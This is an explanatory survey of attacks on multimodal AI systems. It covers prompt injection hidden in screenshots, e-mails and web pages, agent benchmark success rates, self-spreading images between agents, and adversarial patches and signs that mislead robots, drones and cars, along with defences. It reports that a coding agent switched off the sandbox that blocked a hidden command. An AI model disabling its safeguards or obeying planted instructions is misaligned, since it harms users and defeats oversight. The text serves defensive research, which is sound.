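The weakness first appeared in CLIP, which could only match pictures with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) showed that a handwritten note could mislead it. The Decoder reported that CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when a note on it said "iPod", and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident in the false iPod label than it was in labelling the plain apple correctly.

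CLIP learned to read without being deliberately taught, because many pictures on the web contain words that also appear in their captions, and reading helps to match the two. Some of its internal units came to respond to a concept in different forms, such as the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. This made CLIP vulnerable to what Goh and colleagues called a typographic attack, in which a note reading "iPod" stuck to an apple led CLIP to label the apple an iPod. More detailed candidate captions considerably reduced the error, which suggests that CLIP had detected both the apple and the note, and that the short list of labels forced a choice between them.

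In CLIP, a written word can only change a label. In a large multimodal model, which follows instructions, a note saying "iPod" is a false description, but a note saying "answer only in French" is a request. (Robots and cars that read signs have a similar problem, which the next section covers.)

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) showed that altered images and sounds can carry an attacker's instructions into two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. The altered input made the model either write a text of the attacker's choice or keep up a certain behaviour for the rest of the conversation, which *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes as dialogue poisoning. The model did not need internet access, because an unsuspecting user could give it the image. The survey by Jain and colleagues also lists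 a 2023 study by Fu, Wang and colleagues that used altered images to make language models misuse their tools. *Unbridled Icarus* (2024) cites a post by Rehberger, who got an instruction into Google's Bard through an image in 2023.

### Visible text, hidden text and altered pixels

Visible text is the simplest way to plant instructions. It requires no optimisation or knowledge of the model, and an attacker can put it in a review, an advert or an e-mail. A person would notice it at once, but people delegate tasks to agents so that they don't have to watch.

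An agent can read text that a person doesn't notice because it is in a web page's code, behind another element, or almost the same colour as the background. An agent that works only from screenshots never receives text that the browser doesn't draw, but many agents also read the page's code. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes such a case in Cursor, an AI coding tool. A test page showed the developer a harmless button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked for permission to run it, which the developer could give with one key press.

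A person can't read anything in altered pixels, even on close inspection, so the attacker can plausibly deny having planted an instruction. Altered pixels are also the hardest to make. As earlier sections described, images that change what a model recognises often transfer to closed models, while images optimised to change how it responds mostly don't. Altered pixels are therefore probably better suited to making a model describe an image falsely than to making it follow a command.

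Attackers have the same options with sound. A voice assistant may pick up a spoken command from a television, a faint voice behind the user's, or a waveform that an attacker has optimised. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) studies inconspicuous audio injections that reach a multimodal agent at the same time as other sound.

A model can't reliably ignore text the user didn't write, because nothing enforces the markers that chat software uses to separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tools. The model only learns from training how much weight to give these markers. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) traces prompt injection to models' inability to reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

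Screenshots make the problem worse because the browser's address bar, the shop's own text, a rival's advert and a stranger's review all arrive in one image under one marker. The vision encoder's output vectors describe what is drawn in each patch but don't record who had permission to draw it. The model has to infer who wrote each part from the layout, which an attacker can imitate. Even the address bar can be unreliable. Help Net Security reports that in GitHub Copilot's built-in browser, a page could supply the address that the app displayed, and the app checked only that it looked like a web address.

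### One planted instruction, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer the day's e-mail, and one message contains a request to send a file from the user's computer to an outside address.

1. *Capture.* The agent's software takes a screenshot of the inbox, including the hostile message. A detector could examine the screenshot here, before the model receives it, and remove or flag anything that looks like an instruction.
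2. *Interpretation.* The encoder turns the screenshot into vectors, and the language model reads the request. A robust encoder would help only against altered pixels. Training can make the model more likely to treat the sentence as information about the message than as an order.
3. *Planning.* The model decides what to do next, and may add the file to its list of steps. A separate guard model could compare the plan with what the user asked for.
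4. *Action.* The model outputs a click, some typing or a command, and the software executes it. The software can still refuse, ask the user, or run the command where it has no access to private files.

The cycle then starts again with a new screenshot. If nothing has stopped the attack, the agent's record now includes steps it took for the attacker, which can make the remaining steps look like part of its assigned task.

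The planning step depends heavily on what the user asked for. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hostile e-mails and asked it either to reply to them or to summarise them. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when asked to reply and in 16.7% when asked to summarise. Sending a file is much more like replying to a message than like summarising one.

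### Components that spread or stop an attack

An agent often contains more than one model. A captioner may describe the images on a page, a policy model chooses actions, and an evaluator checks the result and can order another attempt. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, measured how an attack travels between these components. They treat the agent as a graph and give each connection $e$ a weight:

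$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\left[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is a message sent along the connection, and $p_e$ is the distribution of such messages under attack. $\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)$ is 1 if a component that followed the message perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. If 80% of captions carry the attack and the policy model follows half of those, the weight is 0.8 before the policy model and 0.4 after it. A component that lowers the weight blocks part of the attack.

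The researchers wrote 200 adversarial tasks for copies of a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can add one piece of text to their own listing, or change each pixel value in one image by at most 16/256. The attacker's goals include making the agent misreport a price or add a particular product to the basket.

Attacks planted in text succeeded most often against an agent based on GPT-4o, at 40%. Attacks planted in images succeeded 31% of the time when the agent used an open captioner. The attacker could compute the image with the captioner's gradients, and 92% of the resulting captions carried the attack, but the policy model followed only about a third of them. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the attacker had to rely on transfer from CLIP, and the success rate fell to 19%. Without captions it was 10%, partly because the altered image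 filled less than 5% of the screenshot. In a simulation, the same kind of attack succeeded more often when the image took up more of the screen and no other text described it, so phone apps may be easier targets than desktop pages.

Wu and colleagues then added either an evaluator or a value function, which scores possible actions before the agent chooses one.

| Added component | Agent without it | Component sees clean input | Both it and the policy model attacked | Only the component attacked |
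|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

An extra check helps only if the attacker can't reach it. A compromised evaluator makes the agent easier to attack, because it may reject a correct action and recommend the attacker's instead. The differences are modest, since 5 points correspond to 10 tasks out of 200. The result in the last column is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that an attacker can hijack an agent whose policy model never receives altered input.

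### Tests of agents that use a computer

Cao and colleagues built 306 test cases on imitations of five services. They placed hostile text in pop-ups on the Amazon, Booking and BBC pages, and in ordinary Messenger messages and e-mails, with instructions to leak private data, make an unauthorised change, or both. Some agents could control the whole computer and others only a browser. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

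| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | E-mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

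Cao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two Sonnet 3.7 rows to Anthropic's extra layer of defence, which only the whole-computer agent had. That is plausible for the pop-ups, but the two kinds of agent faced different test cases and received the page in different forms, and the agent without the layer did better on Messenger. The setting also mattered for Sonnet 3.5, which often recognised pop-ups as attacks but completed about half of the hostile tasks that arrived as chat messages.

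Liao and colleagues tested agents that look up information on the web and then act on the computer, for example by following installation advice from a forum. They paired 9 harmless goals with 24 hostile ones, with four versions of each pair, to get 864 cases. The attacker can only write where a site lets its users write. In the main test, the agent starts on the page with the planted text, and an attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs.

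Attacks succeeded most often against an agent built on GPT-4o (66.2%) and least often against OpenAI's Operator (7.6%). The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools was 42.9%. Agents attempted far more hostile tasks than they completed, and the GPT-4o agent attempted 92.5% of them. No attack stole data through the forum or shared storage, apparently because doing so took too many steps.

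An agent that lacks the skill to finish the attacker's task becomes more dangerous as it improves. Liao and colleagues tested this on 50 cases where attacks had worked especially well, this time running each task from the beginning. The table breaks down the outcomes for five Claude models.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Agent got lost or could not finish | Agent recognised the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
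| Sonnet 3.7 | 25 of 50 | 22 | 0 |
| Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 17 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 25 |

In most of the other runs, the agent ignored the planted text or stopped abruptly. Attacks succeeded equally often against Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6, but those on Sonnet 3.7 that failed did so mostly because the model made mistakes. Opus 4.6 spotted half of the attacks and carried out the rest. These were the hardest cases, so the rates overstate the risk from an average planted instruction.

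### What developers report

Newer models do much better in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, some involving a graphical screen, and 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition and that worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

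Anthropic ran the comparison itself, so the results call for some caution, though the test did not obviously favour Claude. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to customers. Results on a fixed set of attacks are also weak evidence of how a model would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it, a problem covered in the section on measurement.

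Results from one setting don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reported tests from Claude Opus 4.6's system card in which all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. On a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

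Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. VentureBeat compared the developers' documents and found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. Readers therefore can't use the companies' own reports to rank their screen agents.

### The arithmetic of exposure

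A low success rate can still add up to a high risk. If each hostile page has a chance $p$ of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success over $n$ hostile pages is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each hostile page has a $p = 0.02$ chance of success and the agent opens $n = 100$ of them, it resists every attack with probability $0.98^{100} \approx 0.133$, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. That chance passes 50% after 35 pages. With $p = 0.002$, which was Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark, 100 hostile pages give about 18%, and 1,000 give about 86%. These counts include only hostile pages, so if one page in 1,000 is hostile, an agent has to open about 100,000 pages to meet 100 of them.

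The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so its predictions for repeated attempts are too high. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. An average of 2% could mean, for example, that attacks work half the time in 4% of situations and never in the others. An agent that stayed in one situation would then have at most a 4% chance of being hijacked, however many attempts the attacker made, but one that met a new situation on every page would still face an 87% chance.

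If a million agents read one hostile page and the attack has a success rate of 0.2%, the attacker can expect 2,000 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Anthropic similarly warns in the system card that one text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

### Spread from agent to agent

An agent that has followed a planted instruction can also pass it on. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million LLaVA-1.5 agents that chatted in random pairs. They put one optimised image into the memory of one agent. The image made the agent behave harmfully and send the image to its next chat partner, which stored it in turn. Almost all the agents soon carried the image, with no further action by the attacker.

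The growth is exponential at first. If every carrier infects one new agent per round, the number of carriers doubles, so one carrier becomes $2^{20}$, or just over a million, after 20 rounds. Growth slows later because carriers increasingly meet other carriers. The spread dies out if agents lose the image faster than they pass it on. Gu and colleagues derive a condition under which a defence provably contains the spread, but leave open how to build a practical defence that meets it.

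All these agents ran the same open model, so an image that worked on one worked on all. Images optimised for harmful behaviour transfer poorly between models, so a population of agents running different models should be much harder to infect this way. Legible text does not have that limitation. It can also persist within a single agent that saves notes for later tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among the four ways research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

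### What each defence costs

The simplest defence is for the developer to instruct the model to ignore orders from web pages. Wu and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues each tested a version of this, and none found it reliable. In Cao and colleagues' tests, it lowered the attack success rate for some combinations of model and website and raised it for others.

*Training models to rank instructions* goes further by teaching them to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text that arrives through a tool. Wu and colleagues suspect that such training is why attacks in their tests succeeded 31% of the time against GPT-4o but 67% against the older GPT-4V. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to put trusted instructions first, still followed the attacker's instructions in about half of Liao and colleagues' 50 hardest cases.

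The ranking is hard to apply because many users want the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. For example, a user may ask it to install a program using the steps in a forum post. An agent that ignored every instruction on the page would be safe but couldn't do the task, so the agent has to distinguish the necessary steps from the planted one. Attacks succeeded less often when the user's request was more specific, but users who can already spell out the steps have less need for the agent.

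*Detectors* look for injections in whatever the agent reads, and their quality varies widely. The best of the published detectors that Liao and colleagues tried found 30% of the injections. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Opus 4.5, the original safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. In coding tests with Opus 5, an attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios without Anthropic's detectors and in 4 with them.

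The drawback is false alarms, for which these tests give no figures. As with filters against jailbreaks, even a small error rate would mostly interrupt legitimate work. Some checks also need a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues had a model describe each image on a page separately and override any text that contradicted its description. This stopped nearly all attacks through the captioner, but each image needed its own call to the model, and 70% of the pages had more than ten images. An attacker who targeted the new descriptions could still make up to 38% of them carry the attack.

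*User confirmation* seems to explain Operator's good result. When Liao and colleagues simulated a user who approved everything, the success rate of attacks on Operator rose from 7.6% to 30.9%. Operator asks for the user's attention before important actions and when it detects a possible injection. In the 50 hardest cases, detection stopped 30 attacks and requests for permission stopped only 3. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a detector backed by an attentive person than for routine permission requests.

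Real users are often inattentive. Security researcher Gal Weizman told Help Net Security that coding assistants are unusable until the user marks a project as trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Frequent requests for approval also keep users from doing something else while the agent works, which is the reason for having one. Asking only before rare and irreversible actions, such as a payment, interrupts users less and is more likely to get a considered answer.

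*Restricting what untrusted content can trigger* can protect an agent even when the attack goes unrecognised. Anthropic notes that injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. A developer can prevent that combination, for example by blocking an agent that has opened an outside page from reading private files or sending messages until the user starts a new task. Another design fixes the list of permitted actions before the agent reads anything untrusted, so a page can supply a price or a date but can't add an action.

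The restriction has to lie outside the agent's control. In the test described earlier, Cursor's sandbox, which limits what a program can access, blocked the hidden command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Agents can also undermine the same-origin policy, a long-standing browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent fetch data from another site, because the agent had access to both.

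Restrictions rule out some useful work. An agent that can't send anything after reading outside text can't answer e-mail, and one with a fixed list of actions can't respond to an unexpected form. Restrictions also work less well for screen agents than for agents that call well-defined tools. A screen agent has to look at the untrusted page to know where to click, and it is hard for software to predict what a click will do from its position. Cao and colleagues recommend permission limits and a separate guard model but did not measure either.

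Even strict permissions only limit which actions an agent can take. If an altered product photo makes the agent report the wrong price, the user may get a worse deal on a purchase that the permissions allow.

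## Attacks on robots and vehicles that act on what they see

When a robot or vehicle misreads a scene, it acts on the mistake, which can injure someone and often can't be undone. Most attacks on such systems change something in front of the camera, such as a road sign or an object on a table. A few alter the image after the camera has taken it.

### What changes when the output is movement

A chatbot can answer a question about a picture in one go. A robot takes a picture, moves and takes another, often hundreds of times per task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, describe this loop with two equations:

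$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

The model $f$ turns the image $x_t$ and the instruction $l$ into an action $a_t$. That action changes the state $s_t$ of the robot and its surroundings, and the next image shows the result. An error in one action therefore changes the image the model uses to choose the next one.

Small errors in one direction add up over the steps of a task. If a printed patch makes the gripper move 1 mm too far left at each of 200 steps, the gripper ends up 200 mm off. If each error were randomly to the left or right, it would typically end up about 14 mm off. But a robot that can see it has drifted may correct itself. In Wang, Han and colleagues' simulations, robots typically recovered from one of the weaker attacks, and short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt.

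*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) examines adversarial effects that persist in robot models after the patch is gone. One obvious cause is that the robot has already changed the scene, for example by knocking over a bottle.

An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign can't set individual pixels in the camera's image, and doesn't know how far away the camera will be, at what angle, or in what light. Printers reproduce some colours badly, and cameras miss very faint changes, so the sticker usually has to be visible.

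### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, handled these difficulties by optimising one design over many views at once:

$$\min_\delta \; \lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\Big[J\big(f(x + T_x(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the sign, and the mask $M$ confines it to a few areas shaped like graffiti. The first term keeps the change small, and the second penalises colours a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages the loss $J$ over a collection $X$ of views of the sign. $J$ is low when the classifier $f$ gives the attacker's label $y^*$. $T_x$ rotates and scales the sticker to match the sign in each view. The collection included real photographs from different distances and angles, plus versions with altered cropping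 and brightness.

Averaging the loss over viewing positions rules out designs that work from only one. Suppose one design leads the model to assign the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead but 0.05 from three other positions, while another leads it to assign 0.6 from all four. With the usual logarithmic loss, the first design averages 2.25 and the second 0.51, so the optimisation selects the second.

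Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one classifier mistake it for a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 stationary test positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The classifier recognised the unaltered sign every time. On a second classifier, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames from the moving car.

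The researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. With a rougher, partly random crop, the first classifier gave the target label about 70% of the time and the second 60%. They gave a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

A car's camera captures the whole scene, so the car needs a detector to find the signs in it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that such detectors withstood the attack. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of the attack fooled a detector too. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts this dispute and moves the sticker from the sign to the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each object. An attacker can also use light instead of a sticker. In 2022 Zhong, Liu and colleagues misled sign classifiers with shadows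 of simple shapes, which leave no trace on the sign.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled the perception system of a commercial car in real driving. This was a test of one system, and a broader test had a very different result.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on four car models from best-selling brands in the US. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model, though an attack that did work could succeed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor reproduction probably doesn't explain the gap, because the reproduced attacks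 did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original surrogate models.

Part of the reason may be that once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. If the car takes $n$ independent looks and a hiding attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each, it hides the sign throughout with probability $p^n$. With 20 looks, an attack that hides the sign 85% of the time has only a 3.9% chance of hiding it throughout, but one that creates a false sign just 15% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Real looks aren't independent, because successive frames are similar, so the true gap is smaller. But in Wang, Xie and colleagues' analysis, some hiding attacks with reported success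 rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time once memory was included, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A car's sign reader only recognises signs, and other software determines how the car responds. In a vision-language-action model, a single network handles the whole process from image to movement. Like other multimodal models, it takes images and text as input, in this case camera images and an instruction such as "put the bottle in the pot". Many of these models also receive the current positions of the robot's joints.

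The output can take two forms. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, outputs actions as tokens, the way a language model outputs text. Each action consists of seven numbers that specify the change in the gripper's position and rotation and how far it opens. The model divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and gives each interval its own token. Another open model, π0, produces continuous values. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a short sequence of movements. If the robot carries out the sequence before looking again, one misleading image affects several movements.

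Attackers can change the scene, alter the image on its way from the camera to the model, or tamper with the instruction. Wang, Han and colleagues also point to weaknesses in robots' networks and control software that could let an intruder bypass the model. Most of the research concerns patches and objects placed in the scene, because this requires no access to the robot.

### Patches against robot models in simulation

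A simple way to compute a patch is to maximise the distance between the action the model should take and the one it takes. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested seven patch attacks on OpenVLA, including one of this kind. They computed the patches on one group of simulated tasks and tried them on that group and three others. The model's success rate was at most 10% under any attack, and usually zero.

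The same kind of attack did much worse when Wang, Han and colleagues let the attacker see only the first frames of a run and kept the patch fixed after that. With 30 frames, the attack just described made OpenVLA fail about 59% of its tasks on average. Their own method, which draws the model's attention away from the named object and pushes the arm into sharp turns, raised the failure rate to 81%. Both figures include tasks the model would have failed without an attack.

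Patches can also transfer between tasks and models. Companies often start from a public model and train it further on their own data, and Wang, Xu and Li warn that a patch computed on the public model is likely to work on the company's version too. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 64% across 12 robot models in simulations based on real set-ups, compared with 18% to 21% for the strongest earlier attacks. A model has to find its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement, so the patch suppresses the visual features of the real arm and supplies those of a phantom one.

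*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) instead ties the patch to the objects in a task and optimises it against the part of the model that produces actions. It reports that the attack transfers across five robot models.

Most of these attacks make the robot fail. A robot that moves as an attacker chooses could do more harm than one that fails by, for example, dropping a bottle. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a natural-looking patch intended to trigger an action the attacker has chosen whenever the robot sees it. The attacker needs either the model's gradients or the ability to send the model images and observe the robot's actions.

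Attackers can also use three-dimensional objects. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) placed a patterned sphere 3 cm across in the scene, and success fell by an average of 31% to 40% for π0 and another model, RDT, on 13 benchmark tasks. In a harder version with clutter and changing light, the models succeeded only about 2% of the time with the sphere present. If the drops are in percentage points, however, the models had succeeded only about a third of the time in that version without the sphere. Clutter and lighting would then have caused a large share of the failures even without an attacker.

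### Changing one object in the picture

An attack that scrambles the whole scene may be easy to notice. In an example from *ADVEDM* (2025), an older attack made a driving model describe a plate of fruit and a cat, then report that it couldn't make a driving decision. To cause a dangerous movement, the attacker needs the model to make a decision that is wrong but still fits the situation.

ADVEDM therefore removes or adds one object in the model's perception and leaves the rest intact. It minimises a sum of three losses:

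$$w_1 L_{\text{cls}} + w_2 L_{\text{p}} + w_3 L_{\text{fix}}$$

When the attack removes an object, the first term moves the embedding of the whole image away from the object's name. The second makes the patches that show the object resemble blank ones. The third keeps the other patches' vectors close to their original values, weighting each patch by the encoder's attention to it. To add an object, the attack makes an empty part of the scene produce vectors similar to those of a reference picture of the object. In one example, removing the vehicle ahead led a driving model to recommend accelerating, and adding a pedestrian led it to brake.

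When the attacker had access to the vision encoder but not the language model, removing an object produced the intended wrong driving decision in 74.5% and 80.8% of cases on two sets of road scenes. Adding an object succeeded in 71.5% and 76.3% of cases, while older attacks averaged below 20%. On pictures of objects for a robot arm to handle, removal succeeded in 68.8% of cases and addition in 64.5%.

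On the closed models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, attack success fell by about 20 points for removal and 30 for addition. The real drop is probably larger, because the comparison used image descriptions instead of driving decisions and the attack on the closed models had twice the pixel budget (16/255 instead of 8/255).

ADVEDM also requires the attacker to alter the digital image, for example by intercepting it between the camera and the model. An attacker with that much access might have easier ways to cause a crash. The researchers leave printed versions of the attack to future work.

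### Signs that drones and cars obey

Multimodal models can take text in a scene as an instruction, so a written sign may redirect a vehicle without any pixel-level optimisation. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL. They searched for wording and colours that worked across many views, then tried the signs on new images. The table shows how often the model made the attacker's choice.

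| Task | Type of test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | simulated | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car | simulated | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car chooses its next move | edited street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | printed sign | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
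| Robot car, sign beside the route | printed sign | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the attacker's choice even when there was no sign, so its attack success rates overstate the effect of the signs. In the driving task, adding the sign raised the rate by only 18 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better ability to read text.

In a simulation where the drone kept flying and taking new pictures, the sign diverted it to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the safer roof. The robot car, a small laboratory vehicle, had another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it then cited the sign as evidence that moving was safe and instructed the car to proceed.

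Signs that no attacker placed can also mislead a model. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tests an unprotected model on edited street scenes. The model's user had asked it to drive ahead, but it followed an advert's instruction to turn right. It also drove past a road-closed sign. The paper's defence judges whether a sign is relevant before the model acts on it, and it correctly dismissed the advert. Ignoring all text would also prevent the wrong turn, but the car would then miss the road-closed sign.

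### Does simulated success overstate the danger?

A simulated attacker often has a clean view of the patch and a model to optimise against, which is good reason to doubt that the results carry over to real machines. The tests on commercial cars support that doubt, but physical trials on robots show that attacks can still work when printed and viewed through real cameras.

Wang, Han and colleagues put an 18 by 18 cm printed patch in front of an overhead camera while OpenVLA controlled a real robot arm. In 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The results include no comparison with an ordinary poster, so some of that drop might come from having any large, unfamiliar picture in view. The patch also faced the camera throughout, and the attacker had information from inside the model.

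The printed signs in *CHAI* also worked about as well on GPT-4o as the simulated ones. But Burbano and colleagues computed these success rates from the commands the model gave when shown photographs taken by the robot car's camera under varied conditions, so the rates don't show how often the car would have collided with something.

The successful physical trials and the failures on commercial cars differed mainly in their targets. Eykholt and colleagues attacked models they had access to, as did Wang, Han and colleagues, and the *CHAI* signs relied on text that any capable model can read. The cars used unknown models inside software that stores earlier detections. A simulation of one model is therefore weak evidence about a finished car, but it may be a fair guide to a robot that runs a public model with few other checks. The car tests also date from 2024 or earlier and involved sign-recognition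 systems, so they don't show how a car controlled by a multimodal model would respond to a written sign.

### Defences for machines that move

Robots can check their cameras against sensors that a patch doesn't affect. The method of Wang, Xu and Li uses the joint sensors, which measure where the arm is without looking at it. From those readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, it calculates which patches of the image should show the robot. It then checks where the encoder's features look most like a robot and measures the mismatch:

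$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k \min_{j \in R} \|p_k - p_j\|^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of robot-like evidence in image patch $k$, $p_k$ is the patch's position, and $R$ is the region where the robot should be. If 80% of the evidence is inside $R$ and 20% comes from a printed patch 10 positions away, the mismatch is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 10^2} \approx 4.5$. When the mismatch is too high, the system makes the encoder ignore the most suspicious parts of the image until it falls.

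The check needs no extra training, but it requires trustworthy joint sensors and a precisely calibrated camera. Wang, Xu and Li report that it improved task success under attack, and that two attacks designed to evade it became less effective at disrupting the robot. It would probably miss an attack like ADVEDM, which can hide a cup or a pedestrian without changing how the arm looks, and it cannot judge whether a written sign is true.

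Cars can check camera data against radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. How much this helps depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool each of two sensors 10% of the time, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker can hide a real obstacle only 1% of the time but cause false braking 19% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, these figures are reversed.

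A vehicle's sensors may not fail independently. Burbano and colleagues cite earlier attacks that feed false points to a LiDAR, and others that use 3D-printed objects to mislead vehicles' perception. LiDAR also can't confirm what a sign means, though a stored map could show that a junction should have a stop sign.

*Limits on motion* reduce the harm from a wrong decision without having to detect it. An engineer can cap an arm's speed and force, or keep it out of the space where people stand. An *independent safety controller* adjusts such limits to the situation and overrides the model when necessary. For a car at speed $v$, with reaction time $\tau$ and braking deceleration $b$, a simple rule is that it must be able to stop within the free distance $d$ ahead:

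$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

With 20 m of clear road ahead, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car may travel at up to 11.9 m/s, or about 43 km/h. The controller enforces this limit whatever the multimodal model recommends. But if the controller gets the distance from the same camera and encoder as the model, one altered image can cause both to fail.

Such a controller could stop the robot car before it hit the obstacle, even if the model followed the sign. It would not stop an arm from putting the wrong bottle in the pot, because that movement is physically safe. The robot-arm trials recorded failed tasks, not damage or injuries, so their results don't show how many failures a motion limit would have made harmless. Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that brakes sharply for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind, and a drone in an emergency still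 needs a safe place to land.

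## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

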